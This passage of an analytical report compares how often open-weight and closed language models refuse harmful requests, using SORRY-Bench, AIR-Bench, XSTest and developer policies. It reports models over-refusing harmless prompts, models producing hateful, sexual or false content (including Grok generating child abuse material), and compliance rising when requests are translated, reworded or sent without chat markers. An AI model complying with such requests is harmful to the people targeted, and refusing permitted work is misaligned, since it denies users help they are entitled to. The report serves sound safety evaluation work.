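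With only ten prompts, a single prompt can also change a model's score noticeably. GPT-4o refused one prompt 40% of the time and GPT-5 never refused it, which accounts for 4 of the 13 percentage points between their overall refusal rates.

The closed models were also much larger than some of the open-weight ones. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, had the lowest refusal rate, and one of its replies was partly nonsense. The smallest Phi-3 model gave off-topic answers to one of the prompts, while the newer and larger Phi-4 sometimes refused and sometimes suggested less hateful content. A small model may fail to refuse because it doesn't understand the request, which could happen whether or not its weights are public.

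ADL calls the work an exploratory case study and says its sample of models isn't representative. The study is good evidence that some popular downloadable models will produce antisemitic or dangerous material with little persuasion, but weak evidence about how they compare with closed models.

### Sexual material that nearly all developers forbid

"Sexual content" can mean anything from the abuse of children to advice about dating, and benchmarks divide it up differently.

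| Benchmark | Mostly forbidden material | Mostly contested material |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | #9 Sexual crimes; #20 Child-related crimes | #25 Advice on adult content; #26 Sexually explicit content |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Child Harm; non-consensual nudity | Adult content; erotic content; monetized sexual content |
| AILuminate | Child sexual exploitation; sex-related crimes | Sexual content |
| HELM Safety | No separate category | Sexual content |

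MLCommons divides the content most clearly, because it grades the three hazards separately. Its "sexual content" hazard covers pornography and erotic chat, so a factual answer to a question about sex wouldn't normally break the rules. HELM Safety, by Kaiyom and colleagues, covers six kinds of risk, one of which is a single "sexual content" category.

As the low SORRY-Bench averages of 9% to 11% indicate, models mostly agree about the forbidden material.

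The average compliance rate can be low even when a few models are very compliant, and a determined user needs only one such model. If six of the 56 models always helped and the other 50 always refused, the average would be about 11%, in line with the published figures, though the real results were surely less extreme.

Some of the compliance may also be with requests unrelated to sexual abuse. The requests in #20 include some about child labour and abduction, and the category for sexual crimes includes prostitution and pornography, which are legal in many places.

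Closed models had weaknesses here too. In AIR-Bench's 2024 results, OpenAI's models refused less reliably in a category about endangering, harming or abusing children. AIR-Bench tests child sexual abuse separately, so this result doesn't show the models wrote sexual material about children.

### Erotica and advice about sex

Developers take very different positions on sexual material for and about adults. In SORRY-Bench, the Claude and Gemini models refused nearly all ten requests for advice on adult topics, on the grounds that discussing such personal matters was unethical. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also refused most of them. GPT-4o answered most of them, in line with a change OpenAI had made to its published rules, but it refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing.

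Xie and colleagues illustrate the same split on their project website with replies from three unnamed models. Two gave the sex advice, but only one wrote the erotica.

A single score for sexual content would hide this. Suppose that GPT-4o answered eight of the ten advice requests. Because it refused all ten requests for erotica, its refusal rate across the two categories would be 60%. A model that refused six requests of each kind would also score 60%, but it would write erotica 40% of the time. Adding the forbidden material would make the total even harder to interpret, because a model could raise its score by refusing sex education without changing how it responds to requests about abuse.

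In AIR-Bench, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused requests for adult and erotic content less often than requests in most other categories covered by Anthropic's own policy, where they refused more than 90%. They were among the strictest models in the comparison, so weak safety training in general doesn't explain their relative leniency on erotica.

The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to, because SORRY-Bench's finding about Claude concerns only advice, while AIR-Bench's also covers erotic writing. Scoring may contribute to the difference too, since a model that writes a mild romantic scene instead of an explicit one could be counted as refusing on SORRY-Bench but not on AIR-Bench.

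Closed models therefore differ from one another on adult material, so any gap between them and open-weight models on adult advice would depend heavily on whether the closed group included GPT-4o.

Open-weight models also seem to restrict sexual content less than hate. The small reference models used for the AILuminate grades broke the rules on sexual content about twice as often as the rules on hate.

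### What ChatGPT and Grok allow now

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would "treat adult users like adults" and permit erotica in ChatGPT for people who had verified their age. By early March 2026, the company had delayed this "adult mode" to work on higher priorities, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026).

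Later that month, OpenAI dropped the plan. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) attributes the decision to safety concerns among investors and OpenAI's teams. One problem was that ChatGPT's age-estimation system was wrong more than 10% of the time, so some children could have accessed erotic content. In September, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) described the project as still under study, with no launch date. ChatGPT still restricted erotica at that point.

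Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that in August OpenAI began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language. This version also has tighter limits on explicit sexual content, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). Elgan, a technology journalist, argues that the launch proves OpenAI could make ChatGPT less harmful for adults too and has chosen not to. This is plausible for some of the restrictions, such as those on self-harm, but less convincing for sexual content, since many adults would reasonably object to rules written for teenagers.

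These changes make ChatGPT's refusal rate depend on whether OpenAI thinks the user is an adult. Benchmarks that send requests to the underlying model, without a user account or an estimated age, may produce refusal rates that don't match what either adults or teenagers experience. When people run open-weight models at home, no provider checks their age or adjusts refusals to match.

Axios reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, generated child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. After xAI released a fix, users could still make sexualized images of people without their consent. A closed service can therefore fail badly even on content that nearly everyone forbids and that models are supposed to agree on refusing. The text benchmarks above would miss failures that involve images.

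After the incident, xAI could change Grok for all its users at once, though its first attempt was incomplete. The developer of a downloadable image model can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting abuse material, but the tool likewise helps only where someone chooses to run it.

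### Closed models that refuse less than open-weight ones

The closest recent measure of hateful and sexual content is AIR-Bench's Content Safety domain, which combines them with violence, self-harm and harm to children. Open-weight and closed models' scores overlapped in both sets that the Future of Life Institute collected. In November 2025, Grok 4 scored below all four open-weight models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below two of them.

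In May 2026, Grok 4.3 still trailed two of the three open-weight models, though Mistral Large 3 scored far lower than any closed model.

A model can score low in this domain without writing hate speech. It would lose points if its developer deliberately allowed erotica, even if it refused every racist request. Hateful content probably contributed to Grok's low score, though. Tom's Guide reports that Grok ranked worst of the chatbots in a later ADL study of antisemitic and extremist content. ADL had previously condemned antisemitic posts by Grok, and xAI acknowledged the posts and worked to remove them.

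Few separate scores for hate and sexual content are available for the newest models. Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models rarely report results on such benchmarks. HELM's prompt-by-prompt grades for the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues could fill part of this gap. Comparing how often Grok and Mistral Large 3 refused prompts about erotica and about hate would show whether their low scores come from permissiveness toward adult material or from weaker safeguards overall.

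## How much of the difference comes from the way the tests are run?

Test methods can create or hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points in a single category, but they don't explain Mistral's results well. Mistral's models complied more than most others on three benchmarks between 2024 and 2026, each with different requests, judges and scoring rules. The finding that other open-weight models have caught up on AIR-Bench is less certain, because it depends partly on GLM 5.1, whose scores on different tests are hard to reconcile.

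### Blocked requests that count as refusals

Google's Gemini models ran behind a service filter in the 2024 AIR-Bench tests. When the filter blocked a request, the testers received an error, which Zeng and colleagues scored as 1, the same as a refusal, without using the judge. The benchmark therefore compared Gemini plus a filter with open-weight models on their own. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked just behind the Claude models, and the filter may have raised its rank.

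Stanford NLP labels the files for these Gemini results "safety-default". It also hosts a second run of Gemini 1.5 Pro with blocking set to "none". Comparing the two runs category by category would show how much the filter added.

The effect probably varies by category. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. A second layer, which app developers can't turn off, covers severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. These filters are most likely to raise Gemini's scores for hate, sexual content, weapons and cybercrime. They probably have little effect on AIR-Bench's many requests about privacy and discrimination. Fraud is harder to predict, because Google defines dangerous content as anything that promotes or facilitates harmful acts, which could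 include a scam letter.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, Gemini's adjustable filters are now off by default, so they probably block fewer requests in newer tests. Even if they still added 10 points to Gemini's score, they would raise an average of five closed models by only 2 points.

Filters now matter more for some Claude models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six closed models and recorded which ones the filter stopped and which the model refused. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's filter stopped 794 prompts and the model refused 790. OpenAI's filter stopped 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's stopped 38 and 19 for two Gemini models. The filters blocked almost no requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

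On Jordan's 191 HarmBench prompts, the filter stopped 35% of the requests to Opus 5, and the model refused another 60%. Without the filter, the refusal rate would have been 60% instead of 94% if Opus 5 had answered every blocked prompt. It would probably have been higher than 60%, because the model refused 91% of the prompts that reached it, and the blocked ones were probably at least as bad.

Other researchers leave blocked requests out. Li and colleagues counted them as neither compliance nor refusal. Filters blocked 2% of the requests in their study, or about 64 out of 3,200. Leaving these out barely changes the average over 16 models, but if they all came from one model's tests, they would be about a third of its 200 requests.

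Whether to count a filter's block depends on what researchers want to measure. Someone using a closed model through its normal service can't avoid the filter by downloading the weights, so the combined score for the model and filter describes what that person can obtain. To judge whether a developer trained its model more carefully, researchers should instead either remove the filter from the closed model or add a similar one to the open-weight model.

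### What ten requests can show

If a model complies with three of SORRY-Bench's ten fraud requests, its observed compliance rate is 30%, but ten other fraud requests could easily have produced a different rate.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. A common method for small samples, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

limits = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

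Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of requests and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the part before the ± sign is 0.492, the part after it is 0.343, and the divisor is 1.384. The limits are (0.492 − 0.343) ÷ 1.384 and (0.492 + 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% and 60%.

GPT-4o refused all ten SORRY-Bench requests for sexually explicit writing, but ten requests leave considerable doubt about its compliance rate. The interval for that rate is 0% to 28%.

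Pooling more replies narrows the interval. Each row below has the same 30% compliance rate.

| Replies counted | Compliant replies | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| One model, one category | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| One model, four categories | 12 of 40 | 18% to 45% |
| Ten models, one category | 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |
| One model, all 44 categories | 132 of 440 | 26% to 34% |

Pooling results across models lets researchers estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models in a harm category. If ten open-weight models complied with 50% of the fraud requests and ten closed models with 30%, the gap would be 20 points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 33 points.

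That calculation wrongly treats all 200 replies as independent. Every model receives the same ten requests, so one oddly worded request can affect all the models' results. Models from the same developer also tend to behave alike. The true uncertainty about fraud in general is therefore larger.

Testing more requests reduces the margin of error more than repeating the same ones. One of Jordan's experiments measured how an earlier request affected Claude Opus 5's compliance. Asking each of 60 questions ten times instead of once cut the margin of error from 12.9 points to 8.6. Using 60 questions instead of 10, with ten attempts at each, cut it from 19.4 points to 8.7.

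AIR-Bench does better, with an average of about 127 prompts in each of its 45 mid-level categories. If a model complied with 30% of the prompts in a category, the confidence interval would run from about 23% to 38%. But most of those prompts are rewordings, and each category has only about 42 distinct requests. If models always treated the rewordings like the originals, the interval would widen to about 18% to 45%.

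Searching many categories for the largest gap can also turn up differences that are due to chance. If open-weight and closed models behaved identically, a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about two of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories. A large gap in one category therefore needs to be confirmed with new requests, especially if nobody predicted it beforehand.

### Empty and cut-off replies

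A failed reply can look like a safe one. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, which is enough for a refusal but could cut off a long answer before the model gives much help.

The limit would be a bigger problem for newer models that write hidden reasoning before they reply, because some services count that reasoning toward the same limit. Jordan found that GPT-5.6 Sol returned no visible text with limits below 1,024 tokens, and GPT-5 mini returned none below 2,048. Under the 2024 limit, both would probably have returned blank responses.

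A blank reply would count as a refusal on SORRY-Bench and probably score 0.5 on AIR-Bench. Both are better scores than a harmful answer would get, so a model that often runs out of tokens could seem safer than one that finishes its replies.

Cut-off replies would distort the gap only if they affected one group more than the other. Open-weight and closed developers both release reasoning models, so the distortion could go in either direction. Testers can mostly avoid the problem by raising the token limit. Jordan allowed the models under test at least 4,096 tokens and treated nearly empty, cut-off replies as failed attempts. The final data contained only one such reply.

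### Did GLM 5.1 refuse too much?

GLM 5.1 leads the May 2026 AIR-Bench table but did very badly on XSTest. According to Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, that test pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. A harmless prompt might ask how to kill a computer process, for example. The test has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

A model that refused everything would get the 200 unsafe prompts right and the 250 harmless ones wrong, scoring 0.44. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46. If it refused every unsafe prompt, it answered only about 7 of the harmless ones. The six closed models in Jordan's study wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of the same harmless prompts.

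GLM 5.1's other scores in the Future of Life Institute's tables don't fit extreme over-refusal, which seems an obvious explanation for its AIR-Bench lead.

| Test | GLM 5.1's score | Score for refusing everything |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIR-Bench average | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | about 1.00 |
| HarmBench | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| BBQ | 1.00 | 0.00 |

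If GLM 5.1 had refused nearly everything, it should have done much better on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. Instead, it had the lowest score of the eight models on SimpleSafetyTests. It also answered the BBQ questions about social bias perfectly, which it couldn't have done by refusing.

The XSTest score of 0.46 is also unlikely to be a simple typing error. GLM 5.1's published average for the five HELM Safety tests is 0.81, which matches the mean calculated with 0.46. If the correct XSTest score were 0.96, the average would be 0.91.

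Failed replies could explain part of the pattern. If many of GLM 5.1's XSTest replies were blank, the judges might have marked them as wrong on the harmless prompts. Blank replies could also have raised its AIR-Bench score above what its refusals alone would produce. But they should have been scored as safe on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, unless HELM handled failures differently there. None of these explanations fits all six scores, so the cause is still unknown.

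The answer matters for the AIR-Bench gap because an inflated score for GLM 5.1 would hide a lot of compliance by the other two open-weight models.

XSTest can detect a problem this large, but most leading models now do too well on it for smaller differences to show. On FalseReject, a harder set of harmless prompts, the models in Jordan's study wrote refusals between 15% and 45% of the time. Filters add to these refusals. Of the 794 prompts that Anthropic's filter stopped for Opus 5, 517 came from sets that their creators had labelled harmless.

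Mistral Large 3 scored 0.94 on XSTest, so it got about 6% of the 450 prompts wrong. Even if all those mistakes were on unsafe prompts, it refused at least 85% of the unsafe prompts. The model therefore refuses many simple, plainly unsafe requests, and its low scores on AIR-Bench and HarmBench must come largely from other kinds of request.

### Errors in the Gemini scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ. Bias is very unlikely to be the cause, because each question has three possible answers and random guessing would get about a third right. BBQ requires an exact match with the correct option, so blank replies or answers in the wrong format would explain the zero much better.

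The Future of Life Institute's table seems to leave this zero out of Gemini's average. Gemini's published HELM Safety average is 0.87, which is the mean of its other four scores. Including the zero would reduce it to 0.70.

Mistral Large 3 scored 0.14 on BBQ, also far below random guessing, but its published average of 0.67 includes that score. Without it, the average would be about 0.80. The two models may have had the same formatting problem, but it lowered only the open-weight model's average. Including Mistral's BBQ score widens the gap between the two averages from about 0.07 to 0.20.

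Gemini's published AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is also clearly wrong. Its four domain scores range from 0.81 to 0.85, and no weighting of them could produce an average below 0.81.

In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table, all eight averages match the plain mean of the four domain scores. By the same method, the May 2026 averages should be 0.83 for Gemini, 0.79 instead of 0.77 for Grok 4.3, and 0.33 instead of 0.40 for Mistral Large 3.

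Gemini's average would be consistent with its domain scores if about 7% of its replies had failed and the average counted them as zeros while the domain scores left them out. This wouldn't explain Mistral's average, which is too high for its domain scores. The averages and domain scores could also come from different runs. They may also cover different items, since HELM's released data for Zeng and colleagues' benchmark contain 7,723 items, about 2,000 more than the original test.

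These discrepancies change the overall gap modestly. Closed models lead open-weight models by 0.13 in the published averages and by 0.17 in averages calculated from the domain scores. The domain scores are safer to use because they at least allow a direct comparison within each kind of harm. Checking the individual replies for blanks and errors would help settle which figures are right.

### Language and wording

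The main results from all three benchmarks come from English requests. Xie and colleagues also gave translated SORRY-Bench requests to the eight models in their rewording study. The table shows compliance rates for four languages, calculated from the changes they published.

| Model | Release | English | French | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 30% | 32% | 32% | 31% |
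| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 16% | 21% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemma 7B | Open-weight | 18% | 26% | 31% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open-weight | 22% | 27% | 28% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 35% | 43% | 39% | 69% |
| Vicuna 7B | Open-weight | 35% | 42% | 50% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 67% | 74% | 70% | 18% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | Open-weight | 68% | 67% | 65% | 27% |
| **Gap, in points** | | **18** | **20** | **20** | **8** |

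The gap is similar in English, French and Chinese but less than half as large in Tamil. The models also rank very differently in Tamil. Gemma complied with the fewest English requests of any open-weight model but the most Tamil requests of any model in the table. Mistral 7B complied with 67% of requests in English and 18% in Tamil.

Xie and colleagues found that Mistral 7B struggled with Tamil, so many of its apparent refusals in that language were probably unusable replies rather than signs of greater caution.

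*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) separated refusals from unusable replies. It tested four small open-weight models on the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the English requests but only 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Most of the other Somali replies were off topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Only 30 of the 400 Somali replies gave substantive help, and only nine of those were coherent passages in Somali.

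The scoring rule has a large effect when many replies are unclear. Llama 3.1 8B refused 7 of the Somali requests, complied with 12 and gave unclear replies to 81. Its refusal rate is 7% if only clear refusals count, but 88% under SORRY-Bench's rule, which counts unclear replies as refusals. AIR-Bench, which gives unclear replies half a point, would give it an average score of about 0.48. Disagreement between judges is a smaller concern, since two judge models in Li and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.87 on whether replies complied.

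Language could also change which categories look safest. In Dahir's results, refusals fell by an average of 80 points for privacy but only 53 for misinformation. If a model refused privacy requests 20 points more often than misinformation requests in English, changes of that size would reverse the order in Somali. Each category had only 10 to 20 requests, so these figures are rough. Dahir tested no closed models, so the results can't show whether the gap between open and closed models would widen.

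Even small changes in English wording affect compliance. SORRY-Bench phrases its original requests as commands. When Xie and colleagues turned them into questions, Mistral 7B's compliance fell by 13 points and GPT-4o's rose by 2. Across the same eight models, the gap between open-weight and closed models shrank from 18 points to 12.

Chat models expect hidden markers showing where each message begins and ends. A closed service normally adds these itself, but someone running downloaded weights may have to supply them. Xie and colleagues found that leaving them out raised compliance by 7 to 30 points for Llama 2 and Gemma, though Llama 3 was much less affected. A tester who forgets the markers could therefore create a sizeable gap between open-weight and closed models, even when both receive the same requests.

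### Which models represent each company

The choice of models can change which category has the largest gap. On AIR-Bench in May 2026, Societal Risks had the largest gap, but removing only Claude Opus 4.7 leaves it tied with System & Operational Risks at 0.20.

Testing one model per company also hides differences between a company's models. On the HarmBench prompts in Jordan's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote refusals 98% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 60%, mainly because the filter had already stopped many of Opus 5's requests. GPT-5 mini refused 94% and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 92% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash 82%. Replacing each company's flagship with its cheaper model could therefore change the closed-model average noticeably, with refusals rising for some companies and falling for others.

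## Do the differences follow developers' own policies?

A developer's published list of banned uses is a poor predictor of what its models refuse. Mistral bans fraud, hate and misinformation on its own services, but its models help with such requests more readily than most. A developer's safety training matters more. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies, and in the hardest of OpenAI's own tests, they produced unsafe content slightly less often than its closed model o4-mini.

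If developers' policies explained the gap between open-weight and closed models, each model would refuse what its developer forbids. When a developer changed a rule, refusals would change mostly in the category that rule covers. A developer's open-weight and closed models would also behave alike, at least where the same rules cover both.

### How well models match the written rules

Zeng and colleagues matched the AIR-Bench categories to the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. The two written policies were about equally strict. Anthropic's policy covered 31 of the 45 mid-level categories, and OpenAI's January 2024 policy covered 32.

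Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of the requests in most of the categories that Anthropic banned. The newest GPT-3.5 Turbo refused less than 40% of requests on average across the categories that OpenAI banned. OpenAI's models were particularly weak at refusing requests involving fraud, political persuasion, depictions of violence and monetized sexual content, although OpenAI's policy covered all four.

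The Claude 3 models' refusals did not always match Anthropic's policy either. The policy covered advice in heavily regulated fields, such as medicine and law, but the models refused fewer than 20% of those requests. They also refused fewer than 70% of requests to make automated decisions about people.

These gaps are probably less serious than they look. Rules about professional advice usually depend on who is giving it and whether a qualified person checks it, and the model doesn't have that information. Meta, for example, forbids the "unlicensed practice" of a profession, so a doctor who uses its model to draft advice doesn't break that rule. Zeng and colleagues also point out that AIR-Bench treats the model as the whole system, while a real business might have a person review each decision.

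No licence or human reviewer makes a scam acceptable, so the low refusal rates of OpenAI's models on fraud are better evidence of a mismatch between policy and behaviour.

A model's description of its own rules is a poor guide to how strict it is in practice. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to describe their policies on 45 kinds of request, then tested them on SORRY-Bench. The models that described the strictest rules were not the strictest when tested.

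| Model | Release | Categories in which the model said it always refuses | SORRY-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 9 of 45 | 67% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 20 of 45 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 34 of 45 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 36 of 45 | 56% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to always refuse to promote a religion, but it then complied with all ten requests to do so. It may have generated the rule only when Mittal asked for one.

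Models sometimes follow their developers' written rules more closely in how they refuse than in whether they refuse. OpenAI's model specification calls for short refusals with a brief apology and no lecture. *SpecEval* (2025) found that most models other than OpenAI's did poorly on this rule. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

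That is decent evidence that OpenAI's written guidance reflects how it trains its models. But two Llama models also usually gave no reasons when they refused, so short refusals can have other causes. *SpecEval* also found that Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better overall, despite their longer refusals, so a model can evidently fit a specification that another company wrote.

### What the open-weight developers forbid

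The table compares Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* with Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The malware entry for Mistral also draws on *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| Kind of harm | Meta, for Llama 4 | Mistral, for its own services |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Bans malware and disrupting computer systems | Named no such ban in November 2025; the version dated June 2026 bans malware and exploiting vulnerabilities |
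| CBRN | Bans nuclear uses and activities covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons | Bans weapons development in general |
| Fraud | Bans fraud and impersonation | Bans phishing, financial scams and impersonation |
| Misinformation | Bans disinformation | Bans deliberately false or misleading content |
| Hate | Bans harassment of groups and discrimination in jobs, credit and housing, but doesn't name hate speech | Bans promoting hate and denying the Holocaust |
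| Sexual content | Bans child exploitation, sexual violence and solicitation, but doesn't name adult erotica | Bans child abuse material and intimate images made without consent, but doesn't name adult erotica |

Mistral Large 3 scored far below Llama 4 Maverick in the AIR-Bench domains that contain fraud and hate, even though Mistral's rules on both are more detailed than Meta's. If these rules determined what models refuse, Mistral's models should be at least as strict as Meta's on both.

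One possible reason is that Mistral's policy exempts its open-source models, as well as products that run on a customer's or partner's own infrastructure. Someone who downloads an exempt Mistral model and uses it to write scam letters doesn't break this policy. ConductAtlas' *Scope Exclusion for Non-Platform Deployments* lists the exemption clause as unique among the 352 platforms it covers. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that a September 2026 update left the policy's scope unchanged.

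Mistral sometimes sets rules outside its own platform despite the exemption. ConductAtlas reports that the model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 prohibits weapons development, malicious code and child sexual abuse material.

Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, is the clearest case of a chatbot doing something its developer had banned on its own service. The exemption also cannot explain this case, because the policy covers Le Chat by name. The policy bans spreading false information about current events, but about five months after it took effect, Le Chat complied with eight of NewsGuard's ten English requests to write falsehoods about the war in Iran.

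The Chinese developers often attach fewer rules to their weights. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 235B under Apache 2.0. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also has the MIT licence, according to *Model licenses*, a page by Zro, which offers the model as a service. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences with no list of banned uses, so they don't mention any of the six harms.

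These companies do set rules elsewhere. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* require users of its service to obey the law, and its *Subscription Terms* also bar uses "contrary to public policy and morals". DeepSeek (2026) has separate terms for its products and services. It has also written its own model licence, which has a section on prohibited conduct, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026).

Z.ai has become stricter with its newest large model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability, and Zro reports that the model has a custom licence with safety terms.

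Licences did not determine which models refused more. Llama 4 Maverick has a more restrictive licence than Qwen3 235B, but Qwen3 scored higher in all four domains in the November 2025 AIR-Bench scores. R1's licence is as permissive as Qwen3's, but R1 scored lower than both models in every domain. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even though its licence forbids none of them.

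How Alibaba divides its safety work may be a better clue to the differences. The Future of Life Institute says the Qwen team handles safety in the model and Alibaba's security team adds a second layer. The Qwen team's safety work would remain in the weights that people download, whatever the licence permits.

### Why a ban need not affect training

An acceptable use policy is mainly a contract with users. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Some are meant to stop competitors or particular industries from using a model, which is unrelated to refusing harmful requests.

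Training a model to refuse requests is separate from writing a usage policy. For training, the developer has to collect example requests, decide how the model should respond to each, and adjust the weights until it does so reliably. A company can publish a ban on fraud without doing any of this, or it can train a model to refuse fraud requests and release it under a licence that doesn't mention fraud.

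Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the acceptable use policy, which forbids removing the model's safety measures. Because Meta can't monitor downloaded copies, it asks people to report violations.

Developers say little about enforcement, even on their own services. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined in 2023 disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

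A policy can also differ from what a company wants. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once banned military uses but have since sought defence partnerships. Meta's policy for Llama 4 still bans military use. Mistral's policy bans military content too, although the company seeks defence work and France's armed forces have a customised version of Le Chat. The exemption for products on a customer's own infrastructure may cover that version.

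### What happened when OpenAI changed its rules

A rule change is a better test than a comparison between companies, because the developer stays the same. OpenAI provides two examples, one on military requests and a much more convincing one on advice about sex.

OpenAI removed the ban on military and warfare uses from its policy in January 2024. Zeng and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the two newest refused fewer than 10% of military requests, a lower share than the older two. They see this as a sign that their benchmark can detect policy changes.

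The timing doesn't quite fit, because the older of the two lenient versions, 1106, came out in November 2023 (the numbers in the versions' names are dates), about two months before the policy changed. OpenAI may have changed its internal guidance before it updated the public policy. If so, the public policy didn't cause the leniency, though both could reflect the same decision.

A larger problem is that GPT-3.5 Turbo became more lenient in general. Its average refusal rate across the categories in OpenAI's policy fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. To isolate the effect of the military rule, one would subtract the average drop in the categories whose rules stayed the same from the drop in military refusals:

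effect of the rule = (old − new military refusal rate) − (old − new refusal rate in unchanged categories)

Suppose the older versions refused 35% of military requests and the newer ones 10%, a drop of 25 points. If refusals in the unchanged categories also fell by 25 points, the estimated effect of the rule would be zero. If the older versions had instead refused 80% of military requests, the drop would be 70 points and the estimated effect would be 45 points. The released grades for each prompt would make this calculation possible.

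On adult topics, GPT-4o gave the sex advice that earlier GPT models had mostly refused, but it still wouldn't write erotica. Xie and colleagues link this to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The May 2024 version allowed models to discuss adult topics but not to write erotica on request.

General leniency can't easily explain this pattern, because a model that had just become less cautious about sex would probably have written at least some of the erotica.

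OpenAI published the Model Spec on May 8, and the GPT-4o version that Xie and colleagues tested dates from May 13, so the document was too recent to have shaped the whole model. OpenAI had probably settled the rule internally and trained the model on it before publishing the document. That still supports the view that a developer's intentions determine what its model refuses.

Other models changed just as much without a clear change in the rules. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70B model's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12% to 35%. The rate for Google's closed models fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that such shifts reflect developers' changing priorities and guidelines, but they don't connect either change to a particular rule.

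Mistral's newer ban on malware could provide another test. If its closed models from late 2026 refused many more malware requests than earlier ones, but handled fraud requests the same way, the rule or the thinking behind it would be a likely cause. Its open-source models would be a useful comparison because the policy doesn't apply to them.

### gpt-oss and o4-mini

Comparing open-weight and closed models from the same company removes many of the differences between developers. The best available comparison is in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which compares these two open-weight models with the closed model o4-mini. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow its safety policies by default, used training techniques similar to those for its closed reasoning models, and released them about four months after o4-mini. The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini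 on several tests of ability.

The table shows results from OpenAI's harder safety test, which uses long conversations that resemble real use. Each score is the percentage of replies that contained nothing unsafe under OpenAI's policies. The gap is o4-mini's score minus gpt-oss-120b's, so a negative gap means the open-weight model did better.

| Category | o4-mini (closed) | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | Gap, in points |
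|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-violent hate | 83.2% | 89.5% | 90.1% | −6.3 |
| Threatening hate | 79.5% | 89.8% | 82.9% | −10.3 |
| Threatening harassment | 69.5% | 83.2% | 81.9% | −13.7 |
| Extremism | 93.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 0.0 |
| Illicit sexual content | 85.7% | 91.9% | 85.2% | −6.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 86.2% | 96.7% | 86.6% | −10.5 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 65.8% | 69.2% | 65.6% | −3.4 |
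| Illicit, violent | 84.5% | 81.7% | 74.4% | +2.8 |
| **Average of all 11 categories** | **82.6%** | **88.2%** | **84.8%** | **−5.6** |

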